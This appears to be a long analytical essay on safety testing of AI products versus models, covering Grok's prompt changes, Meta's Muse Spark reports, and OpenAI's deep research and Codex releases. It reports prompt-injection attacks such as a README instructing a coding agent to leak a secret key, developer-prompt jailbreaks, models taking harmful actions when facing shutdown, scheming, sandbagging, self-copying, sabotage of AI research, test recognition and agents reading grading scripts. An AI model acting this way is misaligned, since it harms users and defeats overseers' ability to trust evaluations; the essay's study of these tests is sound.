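However, the improvement is specific to Codex. OpenAI also released the two models in ChatGPT Work and the API, and a developer who builds an agent on the API with different instructions can't count on the same improvement. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only in Codex and tested only the finished product, the model might have seemed fairly honest. The fault would have come back when the company opened an API or somebody edited the instructions.

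OpenAI has also tested a model's behaviour under conditions close to those of the product. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation is much closer to the evidence required for premise 4 than a set of multiple-choice questions is, although OpenAI's engineers probably use Codex for different work than a small business or a student would.

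### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how quickly instructions can make a product worse. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so after a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

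xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised further checks. It also put Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported.

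Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI traced this to an update that had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". The update contained outdated code that made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

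xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which of them matter. Willison (2025) reproduced the resulting statement on his blog. It blamed three lines of instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, a bot that matches the tone will produce more of it. xAI said that the instructions had led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values" in some circumstances.

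None of the three lines instructs the bot to write antisemitic content, and a reviewer reading them might have approved them. The second and third could appear in the instructions for any company's social media account. Someone would have had to run the bot on a sample of real threads, including nasty ones, to see the effect. Even thorough tests of the model before its release would not have caught this effect, because the instructions changed afterwards.

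xAI's phrase about the language model claims more than its experiments could show. The ablations support the view that the new lines triggered the behaviour, since the bot had behaved better without them. They don't show that the model was blameless. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed out in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that such models learn from unfiltered online text, and said the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material. A model with stronger safety training might have stayed polite under the same instructions. Giving those instructions to several companies' models would help to separate the two causes.

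### Whether safety belongs to the model

These cases fit the argument of *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argued that people can't settle whether a model is safe by examining the model alone, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick people into giving away a password. The text may be identical to a genuine message from a bank. The email is criminal because of who sends it and where its link leads, and the model that wrote the text has neither piece of information.

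A developer could train the model to refuse all such emails, but then the model would be useless to the bank. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, for instance in the software that scans incoming email for malicious links. OpenAI had the same difficulty with requests to find flaws in code, and responded by checking who the user was.

AI companies nevertheless assign danger ratings to models. In the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rates the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, rather than Codex or ChatGPT, "Critical" for cybersecurity. The argument for this is that a model keeps its abilities wherever it runs. If thieves copy the model from the company's computers, they get its knowledge of hacking without the filters, monitoring or account bans. A jailbreak likewise lets a user reach an ability that the model's refusals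 had only blocked, not removed.

The scaffold results are consistent with this view, even though the same model can score 42% in one scaffold and 78% in another. A danger rating is supposed to describe the most a model can do in any setup someone could realistically build. That maximum depends on the model and the tools available at the time, not on which product the company sells. Safety in use concerns what happens in one particular setup, with its actual instructions and users.

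The two positions mostly answer different questions. If a model can't design a working pathogen in any setup, no product built on it will help someone do so, and the company can apply that result to every product. If the model can design one, the company can't tell from the rating alone whether a subscriber could get the design out of ChatGPT, because that depends on the refusals, filters and monitoring.

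A low danger rating is very weak evidence that a model will avoid harms that require no rare ability. A language model can easily praise Hitler or write a report without mentioning that a spreadsheet was missing. The relevant measurement is how often the model does such things under the product's own instructions.

People still disagree about what to do when a model is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor advise assuming that attackers will get capable models, and focusing on defences that work regardless. They see testing for dangerous abilities as useful mainly for giving defenders early warning. Someone more worried about catastrophic misuse will answer that some harms, such as an engineered epidemic, have no defence comparable to an email scanner, and that in those cases keeping the model away from most people is very valuable even if it only delays the danger. The right approach probably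 depends on the danger. Software flaws can be fixed before an attack, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while defences against a new pathogen could take much longer to build.

On either view, premise 4 does not hold in general. A company can measure the limits of a model's abilities outside the product if its testers have good enough tools, but it has to measure flattery, false reports and offensive replies in the product itself. Changing even three lines of the instructions requires another round of testing.

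## Models later opened to developers: what the new tests covered and found

Grok got worse within hours of two changes to its instructions. Companies also swap in new models, connect new tools and often open an API eventually. Premise 5, that the product stays as it was when the company tested it, is therefore false for almost any product that lasts. The argument for postponing tests can still hold, but only if the company runs the tests before the change that makes them matter.

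Muse Spark is the best case for checking whether that happens. Meta published a long safety report on version 1.0 in April 2026, when most people could use it only in Meta AI, and another on version 1.1 in July, when outside developers got access. OpenAI's deep research model and GPT-5.3-Codex probably changed less between their two releases, but OpenAI published much less about the second release of each.

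### What Meta put off in April

In April, Meta also opened "a private API preview to select users", as Willison noted in *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (2026), so the release was not strictly product-only. Everyone else had to use Meta AI, and Meta planned its safety work around that.

In April, Meta tested how Muse Spark behaves as an agent, but it postponed fixing the problems the tests revealed. It called the tests "a forward-looking baseline, not an assessment of today's system", because most of the attacks assume that users have connected their own tools. The results were poor. On AgentHarm, a public test of how far an agent gets with openly malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, Muse Spark scored 26.0%, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 (lower is better).

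Meta postponed part of its biology assessment. Its rules distinguish three outcomes: people with modest skills making weapons of low or medium impact, experts reproducing the most dangerous known agents, and experts developing a weapon with new properties. Since Muse Spark had no public API, Meta concentrated on the first two. It thought the model might pose similar risks for the third, and said it would do a full assessment when a future release triggered one.

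### Whether the product excused a weakness

Meta's reason for setting the AgentHarm result aside is somewhat persuasive. With the right tools, an agent can help a user harass a former colleague by finding the person's accounts, writing fifty messages and sending them from fifty addresses. In a chat window, the model can write the messages but the user has to send them, so the weakness does less damage. Google was also already selling API access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 21.6% on the same test.

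But Meta described its product inconsistently. In the summary, it wrote that the assumption about connected tools "does not apply" to Meta AI. In the chapter on agents, it acknowledged that Meta AI already had some third-party integrations and wrote that the assumptions "do not fully apply". Readers of that chapter would want to know how Meta AI behaved with those integrations.

Meta left Meta AI out of the AgentHarm results on the grounds that the threat didn't exist there yet. Although Meta AI had no real tools, Meta could have run AgentHarm on it with simulated ones, as it had done for hacking tasks. The product setting was a fair reason to fix the weakness later, but it didn't justify failing to measure it in the product.

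### What had changed by July

Meta replaced Muse Spark 1.0 with 1.1 in Meta AI and also released 1.1 to developers, in what Fortune (2026) described as a public preview. Developers could use the API to write their own standing instructions and connect their own tools. Most of the comparison below comes from Meta's July report.

| Measure | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeed on the first try | 11.9% | 0.7% |
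| AgentDojo, within five tries | 33.8% | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan ART, first try | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| Gray Swan ART, within 100 tries | 66.6% | 23.8% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| OR-Bench, harmless requests refused | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges solved | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyberGym, real software flaws reproduced | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Cyber risk before mitigations | Moderate or lower | "High" not ruled out |

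AgentDojo and ART both test prompt injection. In AgentDojo, an agent does everyday tasks with tools such as a bank account while an attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads. ART is a private collection of strong attacks that Gray Swan runs itself. Muse Spark became much harder to hijack and also refused fewer harmless requests, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. An attacker with 100 different strategies could still succeed against about a quarter of ART's targets.

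The hacking scores moved in the opposite direction. Version 1.1 solved 76.1% of Cybench's hardest challenges, compared with 27.5% for 1.0. A tester who allowed the models little computing power would have missed this. When Meta counted only what each model solved within 10,000 tokens of output, 1.0 led by 42.5% to 35.4%, because 1.1 reasons for longer before it starts to succeed.

Meta adopted the "high" designation as a precaution. On harder tests, Muse Spark 1.1 was still weak. It produced working exploits for 5 of ExploitGym's 869 known flaws in two hours, while OpenAI reported 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a whole attack across several machines, 1.1 succeeded 0.5% of the time, while 1.0 had never succeeded. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that 1.0 could do the early reconnaissance and sometimes break in,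 but couldn't reliably combine the steps.

The higher risk rating is probably due more to the model than to the API. In April, Meta had already tested 1.0's hacking abilities using a simple agent with a command line and Python, although Meta AI users had no such access. It used the same kind of agent in July, and the scores rose because the model was better. Even if Meta had released 1.1 only in Meta AI, it would still have needed to test the model's hacking abilities.

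### How far the two versions can be compared

The table can't show how opening an API affects a model's safety, because Meta changed the model at the same time. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes 1.1 as a model built for agentic tasks. Meta trained it against attacks and also made it more capable. Nobody has published results for 1.0 before and after an API release.

Meta also revised some of its tests. On its version of StrongREJECT, the jailbreak test, Muse Spark 1.0 scored 44.6% in the April report and 25.2% in the July one. The score fell because Meta had changed the automated judge to count fewer harmless answers as successful attacks, not because the model had improved. Version 1.1 scored 0.5% with the new judge, so the fair comparison is with 25.2%.

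The AgentHarm scores for versions 1.0 and 1.1 cannot be compared fairly. In July, Meta used only the 108 tasks that clearly broke its content policy, and it also checked for answers that the ordinary grading might have wrongly counted as harmful. Version 1.1 scored 3.4% on this set, and Meta published no score on it for 1.0. The drop from 26.0% to 3.4% therefore reflects changes in both the model and the test.

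Meta included Gemini 3.1 Pro in both reports, so its scores provide a rough check. Its StrongREJECT score fell from 81.7% to 51.0%, which confirms that the new judge made a large difference. Its AgentHarm score only went from 21.6% to about 20%, so the new set of tasks was not much easier for Gemini, and most of Muse Spark's apparent improvement on AgentHarm is probably real. Gemini's scores on AgentDojo and ART hardly changed, at about 3% and 1%, which makes Muse Spark's improvements on those tests more credible too.

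In about 79% of runs on Agentic Misalignment, the test in which an agent faces replacement or shutdown, version 1.1 wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Its behaviour differed significantly between those runs and the others. Meta gives a harmful-action rate of about 4% for the runs where the model was suspicious. That can't be right if the overall rate was 1.1%, because 4% of 79% is already about 3%. The figure probably belongs to the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. If so, version 1.1 still behaved far better than 1.0, but its overall rate understates how often it acted harmfully when it voiced no suspicion.

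### Tests that arrived with the API

Meta ran some tests in July that it had not run in April. Because the API has a field for developer prompts, Meta created developer prompts designed to make the model comply with any forbidden request. These succeeded against 1.1 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 10.9% for GPT-5.5 and 49.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The rate for developer-prompt attacks was four times the 0.5% that Meta measured for attacks through the user's message, even though the user-message attacks included conversations of several turns and the developer-prompt attacks used only one. The attacks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is imperfect, but it supports Meta's view that the new field should be tested separately. Meta had optimised the developer prompts against earlier versions of its model, and attackers who can optimise theirs against the released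 version may succeed more often.

The most worrying new result concerns coding agents. For a test called SWE-PI, Meta hid instructions in files that an agent was likely to read, always with the aim of stealing a secret key. In one setup, the agent repairs a real Python project and opens its README for guidance. The README contains an instruction to post the key in a comment or Slack message, where the attacker can read it.

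| Model | Key stolen on the first try | Within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 24.2% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.9% | 99.5% |

In a simpler version of the test, with 21 short tasks and only a command line, the attack never worked on Muse Spark 1.1. The model looks immune to prompt injection in that test, nearly immune in AgentDojo, and quite vulnerable to theft in a realistic coding job. Meta had left out the defences a careful developer would add, so a well-built product should do better. It advised developers to restrict the agent's tools, isolate its workspace and filter outgoing traffic, and promised example configurations.

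Another new test, SAVE-Bench, measured whether a coding agent warns its user about dangers such as a reckless instruction or an existing security hole. Version 1.1 scored 90.7% when the user gave one instruction and 35.3% on a small set of tasks where it could talk to a simulated user. In the first runs, a bug put one of the test's commands into the prompts, and in about 30% of cases agents detected that they were in a test. Some read the grading script or tried to work out how the grader scored them. Meta found and fixed the bug, but a company that leaves new tests until just before an API launch has less time to notice such faults.

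Meta didn't run SWE-PI or SAVE-Bench on version 1.0, so the July report can't show whether April's narrower testing had missed a danger to Meta AI's users. It does show that Meta tested for the new tools and instructions when it opened them to developers, and the argument for postponing tests depends on such testing.

The postponed biology assessment was less satisfactory. In July, Meta listed all three outcomes again and repeated a set of computational design tasks relevant to the third. The score rose from 39.2 for version 1.0 to 55.2 for version 1.1. (Meta had reported 46.2 for version 1.0 in April, so this is another test whose April and July scores can't be compared.) On a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the score rose from 54.1 to 63.2. But Meta gave a "high" determination only for the first two outcomes. It added safeguards for the API and judged the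 remaining chemical and biological risk acceptable as a whole, without a separate verdict on experts developing new weapons.

This may make little practical difference, since a "high" rating on two outcomes already required strong safeguards. But the third outcome involves different people. A trained virologist may ask narrower and more ordinary-looking questions than a novice, and filters that stop the novice might not catch these. The API release should have triggered the full assessment. If Meta carried one out, it didn't publish the result.

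### The API as an upper bound

In July, Meta centred its assessment on the API because the API gives users the most freedom. It treated the additional risk from the API as a "conservative upper bound" on the additional risk from all its products, including Meta AI. This makes sense for hacking, where a developer with a command line can do more than someone in a chat window.

It is less safe to assume that jailbreak results for the model alone apply to Meta AI, because Meta AI's system prompt had made Muse Spark easier to break in April. The July StrongREJECT results cover only the model without that prompt, so they don't establish that the new model was as robust with it. The model alone scored 0.5%, and a product prompt could make that result much worse. Meta could have checked this, as it had in April, and reporting results for Meta AI alongside the model's would have settled the question.

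### Why the API came three months late

The reporting gives little support for the idea that Meta held back the API until the safety tests were done. Such a delay would be evidence that releasing a model only inside a product gives companies time to test it. Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that Meta had postponed the API several times and, at the start of June, had no launch date. A Meta spokesperson replied that partners were already testing it and that the company looked forward to releasing it that month. The API was released on 9 July.

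Accounts of why Meta delayed the API conflict. The most detailed is a Chinese article by 鲍, *再度推迟发布，Meta继续在“AI泥潭”挣扎*, which also relays the Journal's story. It says Meta first planned to release the API with the model in April, then moved it to May because testing had exposed bugs and the company needed to build more infrastructure, and later moved it to June. The Miami Herald also blamed bugs and infrastructure. But The Next Web's *Meta keeps delaying the Muse Spark API developers were promised* said that neither Meta nor the Journal's sources had given a reason, and noted that nobody had mentioned a safety hold.

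Bugs and missing infrastructure most likely caused the first delay, because the claim is specific and two outlets reported it. If Meta did plan to open the API in April, the product-only period was largely unintended. Safety work may still have played some part. In April, Meta said it was focusing on the model's weakness to multi-turn jailbreaks "ahead of broader API availability". Whatever its cause, the delay gave Meta time for this work, and by July the company had nearly closed the gap in its own tests.

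### Deep research and GPT-5.3-Codex in the API

OpenAI released deep research in its API in June 2025, about five months after launching it in ChatGPT. The two versions aren't identical, but this is a much closer comparison than Muse Spark, because OpenAI gave developers broadly the same abilities with different tools.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new system card for the API models, but its developer guide warned about the main new danger, that a malicious web page could make the model leak private records through a search query. The original card contains no measurement of this risk. The product's ban on arbitrary web addresses doesn't prevent it either, because the model can send a search query without making up an address. OpenAI may have tested this privately, but it didn't give developers an attack success rate.

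GPT-5.3-Codex reached the API much sooner. OpenAI released it in Codex on 5 February 2026 and opened API access before the end of the month. Again, OpenAI does not appear to have issued a second system card. It was less necessary here because the launch card already covered outsiders' attacks on the safeguards and long runs with few restrictions. API access mostly changed who could use the model and how OpenAI would trace them.

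No public report appears to link serious misuse to the opening of either API, but this is only weak evidence that the releases were safe. Readers can't tell from a propaganda post which interface its author used, and a company that investigates a suspicious account may not publish that detail. It would also be hard to show that a criminal who used the API couldn't have done the same thing in ChatGPT or Codex. The two cases are consistent with the view that an API adds little risk once a company has tested the model thoroughly, but they can't confirm it.

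### The price of 10,000 reports through an API

An API customer can produce 10,000 deep research reports in a month with a single account. OpenAI's argument that usage limits made deep research a poor tool for propaganda therefore no longer applies to anyone with API access.

Muse Spark's prices allow an estimate of what such a campaign would cost in 2026. Meta charges developers from $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. If each report requires the model to read 300,000 tokens, write 20,000 and run 30 web searches, it would cost about 38 cents for reading, 9 cents for writing and 30 cents for searching. The search figure assumes the price OpenAI charged deep research developers, a cent per search.

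| Route | Accounts | Cost per report | Cost of 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus, 2025 | 1,000 | $2.00 | $20,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro, 2025 | 84 | $1.67 | $16,800 |
| Muse Spark API, 2026 | 1 | about $0.76 | about $7,600 |

The last row is a rough guess about a different model. Agents often resend the same text to the model at every step, and the developer may pay for it each time. If that raised the billed input to about 1.3 million tokens per report, the API would cost as much as a Plus subscription. Money has never been the main obstacle, and the big change is that the attacker no longer has to open and disguise dozens of accounts.

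This can also help the company detect misuse, because ten thousand political reports from a single new customer are easier to notice than 120 from each of 84 subscribers. A propagandist would be harder to detect when using the model through a legitimate business, such as a marketing service with thousands of users. The company would then see one large account with a plausible reason for producing persuasive text, so it matters whether the business passes on an identifier for each user.

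### Products that changed without an API

A product can also gain capabilities that its makers once offered only through the API. Deep research, for example, gained a visual browser, which can click through pages as a person does, as part of ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI let users connect deep research to any app. A subscriber could then have the model read private company records and the public web for the same report. OpenAI had warned API developers about this combination eight months earlier.

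The first of these changes came with a new system card and extensive tests, in which the model was easier to mislead in the visual browser than in the text browser. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new card for the second change. A year after the February 2025 card, the product had far more ways to reach private data than the card described.

Meta AI went through something similar within three months. In April, Meta set aside most attacks that relied on connected tools. In July, it wrote that the assumption of connected tools "applies to the current deployment setting", and mentioned agentic features in Meta AI as well as the API. If Meta had treated the April limits as permanent, its users would have received an agent with an untreated weakness.

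The new features may not involve the language model. In the same week as Muse Spark 1.1, Meta released an image model and let people use it to alter photos from other users' public Instagram accounts without asking the account owners. Fortune reported that this outraged many of them. Testing the image model alone could have checked whether it produces forbidden images, but the complaint was about the product's access to users' photos.

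### A new mode with fewer tests

Deciding which tests to repeat is hardest when a change doesn't alter the model or its tools. On 3 June 2026, Meta added a mode to Meta AI in which several copies of Muse Spark work on one problem. For its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta repeated only the tests it considered relevant to a chat window. These included a written test of hacking knowledge, on which the score rose from 89.8% to 91.1%, but not the practical hacking tests.

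Meta's first reason was that users of the chat window couldn't connect the tools that practical hacking requires. Its second was that ordinary Muse Spark had already fallen short of "high" risk when Meta tested it with such tools. Meta also determined that the new mode wouldn't make the model meaningfully better at attacks for a given number of tokens.

The first reason is good as long as Meta keeps such tools out of the chat window. The part about tokens is weak, because the new mode uses substantially more computing power than ordinary Muse Spark, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that models get better at hacking when they can process more text. Holding the number of tokens constant leaves out much of what Meta changed. Testing the new mode on Cybench's 40 challenges would have been more convincing.

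Meta was right to repeat some tests, because some scores changed. On ProtocolQA, which tests knowledge of laboratory procedures, the score rose from 87.3% to 93.7%. On MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell from 89.1% to 82.5%. Meta tested the new mode with all of Meta AI's safeguards and the older one without them, so the product's instructions, rather than the extra copies, could have caused the drop. Either way, people using the new mode got a less honest assistant on this measure than the April result suggested.

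### Which changes should trigger new tests

Meta promised further reports if it released Muse Spark in "substantially different contexts" or in versions with different risks. That leaves Meta to decide what counts as substantial. The cases so far suggest a more specific rule, that before releasing a change to users, a company should repeat the tests whose results the change could plausibly alter.

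| Change | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Muse Spark 1.1 | Abilities, safeguards and behaviour |
| More computing power or a new scaffold | Muse Spark's multi-agent mode | Abilities with the real tools, honesty |
| New private data or outside text | Deep research connected to any app | Prompt injection, especially data theft |
| New actions | The visual browser | Prompt injection, misuse, accidental damage |
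| New place for instructions | The developer prompt | Jailbreaks through that field |
| Edited system prompt | Grok in July 2025 | Behaviour on a sample of real conversations |
| Higher usage limits | A larger monthly quota | Attack success over many tries |

Opening an API needs a large round of tests only because it brings several of these changes at once. An app connection that lets a chatbot send email can matter more than an API that only returns text.

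Companies will object that they can't run months of expert testing for every update, and the pace of releases gives that objection some support. Muse Spark 1.1 came three months after 1.0. Version 1.2 followed 27 days later, on 5 August, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported version 1.3 on 2 September. It is unclear whether Meta published a separate safety report for 1.3.

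According to the announcement quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026), Meta greatly increased the training on coding tasks for version 1.2 and trained the model together with a new coding agent, Muse Code, so that it would perform at its best there. For the July tests of coding agents, Meta had used OpenCode, a scaffold from another developer. Those results provide little evidence of how capable or safe the newer model is in Muse Code.

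Meta's approach to hacking tests suggests a way to keep the work manageable. Meta first runs Cybench and a larger set of similar challenges, then moves on to slower, more realistic tests only if a model does well enough, as 1.1 did. A company could run cheap automated tests in the product's real setup after every change, and call in outside experts only when a score moves. Biology would need a lower threshold for calling them in, because the harm is much worse and automated questions capture less of it.

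The tests a model must pass before it is opened to developers have to resemble the way developers will use it. AgentDojo alone wouldn't have shown how often Muse Spark 1.1 gives away a key in a realistic coding project.

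## What outsiders can test without an API

Most of the safety figures for deep research, the Codex models and Muse Spark come from the companies that built them or from testers those companies invited. Anyone else who wants to check the figures after a product-only release has only what a subscriber gets, usually a chat window with a usage limit. Codex is a partial exception, because subscribers can run it from their own programs.

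### What a chat window leaves out

Volume is the most obvious problem. OpenAI ran more than 100 hacking challenges on deep research 16 times each, or at least 1,600 runs in total. At launch, a $200 subscription came with 100 queries a month, so one account would have needed 16 months to match that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the computing for a report at 50 cents, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *We're in Deep Research* (2025). At that price, 1,600 reports would cost $800, so computing costs weren't the obstacle.

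Testing by hand produces small samples, which limit what a tester can conclude. If 100 attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% requires about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or two and a half years of testing at 100 attempts a month. A single failure does prove that a fault exists, so testing by hand is much better at finding faults than at measuring how common they are.

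Testers also want to change one thing at a time. Nobody outside Meta can remove Meta AI's system prompt, so an outsider who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the prompt or the model caused it. Testers also need the system to stay the same between tests. Many APIs let developers request a dated version of a model, but a product can change without notice. Meta gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users before the broad release. Two people typing the same question into Meta's assistant at that time could have been using different models without knowing it.

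Outsiders may also lack permission to run these tests. OpenAI's terms of use have long forbidden people to extract output with a program or bypass protective measures, and a large jailbreak study would probably do both. When OpenAI put its own biosafety testers' conversations through its normal enforcement process, staff banned the accounts. A university researcher who tried the same attacks without an agreement with the company could lose the account halfway through the study.

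### Deep research's first three weeks

OpenAI published no system card when it launched deep research on 2 February 2025. Two days earlier, it had published one for o3-mini, a weaker model. Outsiders also couldn't test the early version of o3 used in deep research separately from the product, because OpenAI didn't release o3 under its own name until April.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was looking forward to trying the product but regretted that it came without a card or even a brief discussion of red teaming (attacks by testers looking for weaknesses). OpenAI's announcement had promised "even more rigorous testing" before a wider release. Brundage found this vague because it could mean that OpenAI had run automated tests but not yet brought in human attackers, and it was unclear whether a bad result would end the release. He supported releasing products in stages,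 but he didn't accept that charging $200 a month made any release acceptable.

In a formal reply to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it had tested the early o3 before launch and rated it Medium risk, had run extra tests on web browsing, and would publish a system card when it extended access to Plus subscribers. As Mowshowitz understood the policy, OpenAI tests a model before any release but considers itself obliged to publish safety information only when Plus, free or API users get the model.

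Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had drawn the line in the wrong place, because anyone could pay $200 for access and open more accounts for more queries. He still saw an important difference between an API and a chat window, and had some sympathy for the view that a slow, capped product was mostly harmless. He worried more about how OpenAI would behave under greater pressure and with more at stake.

The card came out on 25 February, 23 days after the launch and about four months before the API, so the lack of an API doesn't explain the delay. Under OpenAI's own rule, a release to Plus subscribers triggered publication, even though they used the same product as Pro subscribers. The rule depended on how many people had access, with the subscription price as a rough substitute for vetting them.

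The card partly answered Brundage. OpenAI wrote that it had done safety tests before the Pro launch, then used the time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". Some of the testing therefore came after paying customers had the product. Those customers also had to decide how to use it without the results. For example, someone who pasted a confidential contract into a question had no published figure for how often a malicious web page could mislead the model.

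### What Meta published with Muse Spark

Muse Spark is a less clear case of late publication, because Meta published a summary on launch day, 8 April 2026. Willison noted that the public needed a Facebook or Instagram login to use the model at launch. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described the company's main safety conclusions and an awkward finding by an outside tester, Apollo Research. Kahn reported that finding the same day, along with the model's 98% refusal rate on a bioweapons test.

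Meta most likely published a first version of the full report in mid-April and revised it later. The current version is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch, but Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, wrote on 20 April that Meta had released a 158-page safety report "last week". Meta's launch posts refer readers to the report, but they don't settle the date because Meta could have edited them after publishing them.

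Even a week's gap between the summary and the report matters, because the summary was much more positive. Meta wrote in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), also dated 8 April, that the results showed strong safeguards across every risk category it had measured. Neither launch post mentioned that Muse Spark did worse than all three of its main rivals on openly malicious agent tasks, or that it took harmful actions in nearly half of the Agentic Misalignment scenarios. Meta had reasons for thinking these results mattered less in a chat product, but readers couldn't judge those reasons until they had the report.

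The full report also gives no quantitative results for Meta's tests of Meta AI against its content policies, which covered many languages and kinds of harm. Meta withheld details of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because publishing them could weaken the protection. That is a good reason to keep a filter's design secret, but it doesn't explain the missing content-policy scores. A parent who wanted to know how Meta AI responds to a teenager asking about self-harm would have had to look for an outside test or try the product.

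Meta also had a credibility problem, so outside confirmation mattered more for Muse Spark than it would have for a company with a clean record. Kahn noted that Meta had used special, unreleased versions of its previous model, Llama 4, to get better benchmark scores than the public version could. Williams recounts that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit".

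### The testers Meta let in

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ran its own tests of Muse Spark's abilities, so readers didn't have to rely on Meta's scores. Meta gave it early access, and it published results for a whole set of tests on launch day. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), these tests took 58 million tokens of output, far more than anyone could collect by copying answers from a chat window. But an outsider without Meta's help had no good way to check that the model Meta supplied was the same one as in the product.

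Outside testers need lasting access to a model to keep scores comparable. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points in April, but in July its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed the old version at 43 and the new one at 51. The scale had evidently changed, so comparing April's 52 with July's 51 would wrongly suggest that the model had got slightly worse.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Its *Scheming research* lists the behaviours Apollo examined in Muse Spark, including sabotage, covert actions, attempts by the model to copy itself elsewhere, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Apollo tested a version from shortly before the launch. According to Meta, Apollo found limited scheming in realistic settings and much more when it gave the model a strong goal and favourable conditions.

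Apollo's most important finding was that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had tested. The model would identify a scenario as an alignment test, sometimes name Apollo, and reason that it should behave well because it was being evaluated. This makes good results harder to trust, since the model may behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested.

Meta followed this up by having another model search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. These signs appeared in 17.6% of samples from public benchmarks and 1.0% of samples from unpublished internal tests. (Meta's summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%.) Muse Spark may have read about the public tests during training, or the internal tests may have been more realistic.

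On three tests, the model did significantly better when it voiced suspicion. For example, it correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% of the time otherwise. But it voiced suspicion in only 8.5% of these samples, so its overall score would have been only about two points lower if it had done no better in them than in the rest. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious trick question is easier both to recognise as a test and to handle correctly. The calculation also leaves out any suspicion the model didn't voice.

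A subscriber who sees a polite, honest answer but not the model's reasoning can't tell whether the model suspected a test. Apollo Research (2026) calls reading the reasoning a primary way to detect such suspicion, and notes that evaluators get this access only when developers volunteer it. Meta couldn't compare Muse Spark with rival models for signs of such suspicion because it lacked their full reasoning.

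Even government testers don't always get to see a model's full reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI laboratory. The testers, from the UK AI Security Institute, had the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 had an API, so an API alone does not guarantee access to a model's full reasoning.

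An ordinary subscriber's questions to Meta AI look like normal traffic because they arrive the same way, while the elaborate scenarios of an invited evaluator such as Apollo may look artificial. Testing in the product could therefore give a more natural picture of some behaviour, although the tester can't see the model's reasoning.

Apollo also tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its product-only launch. It found the model better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research in tests of that ability, with near-perfect scores that beat the human baselines. But early access doesn't always lead to a formal assessment, and Apollo declined to give one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was available through an API.

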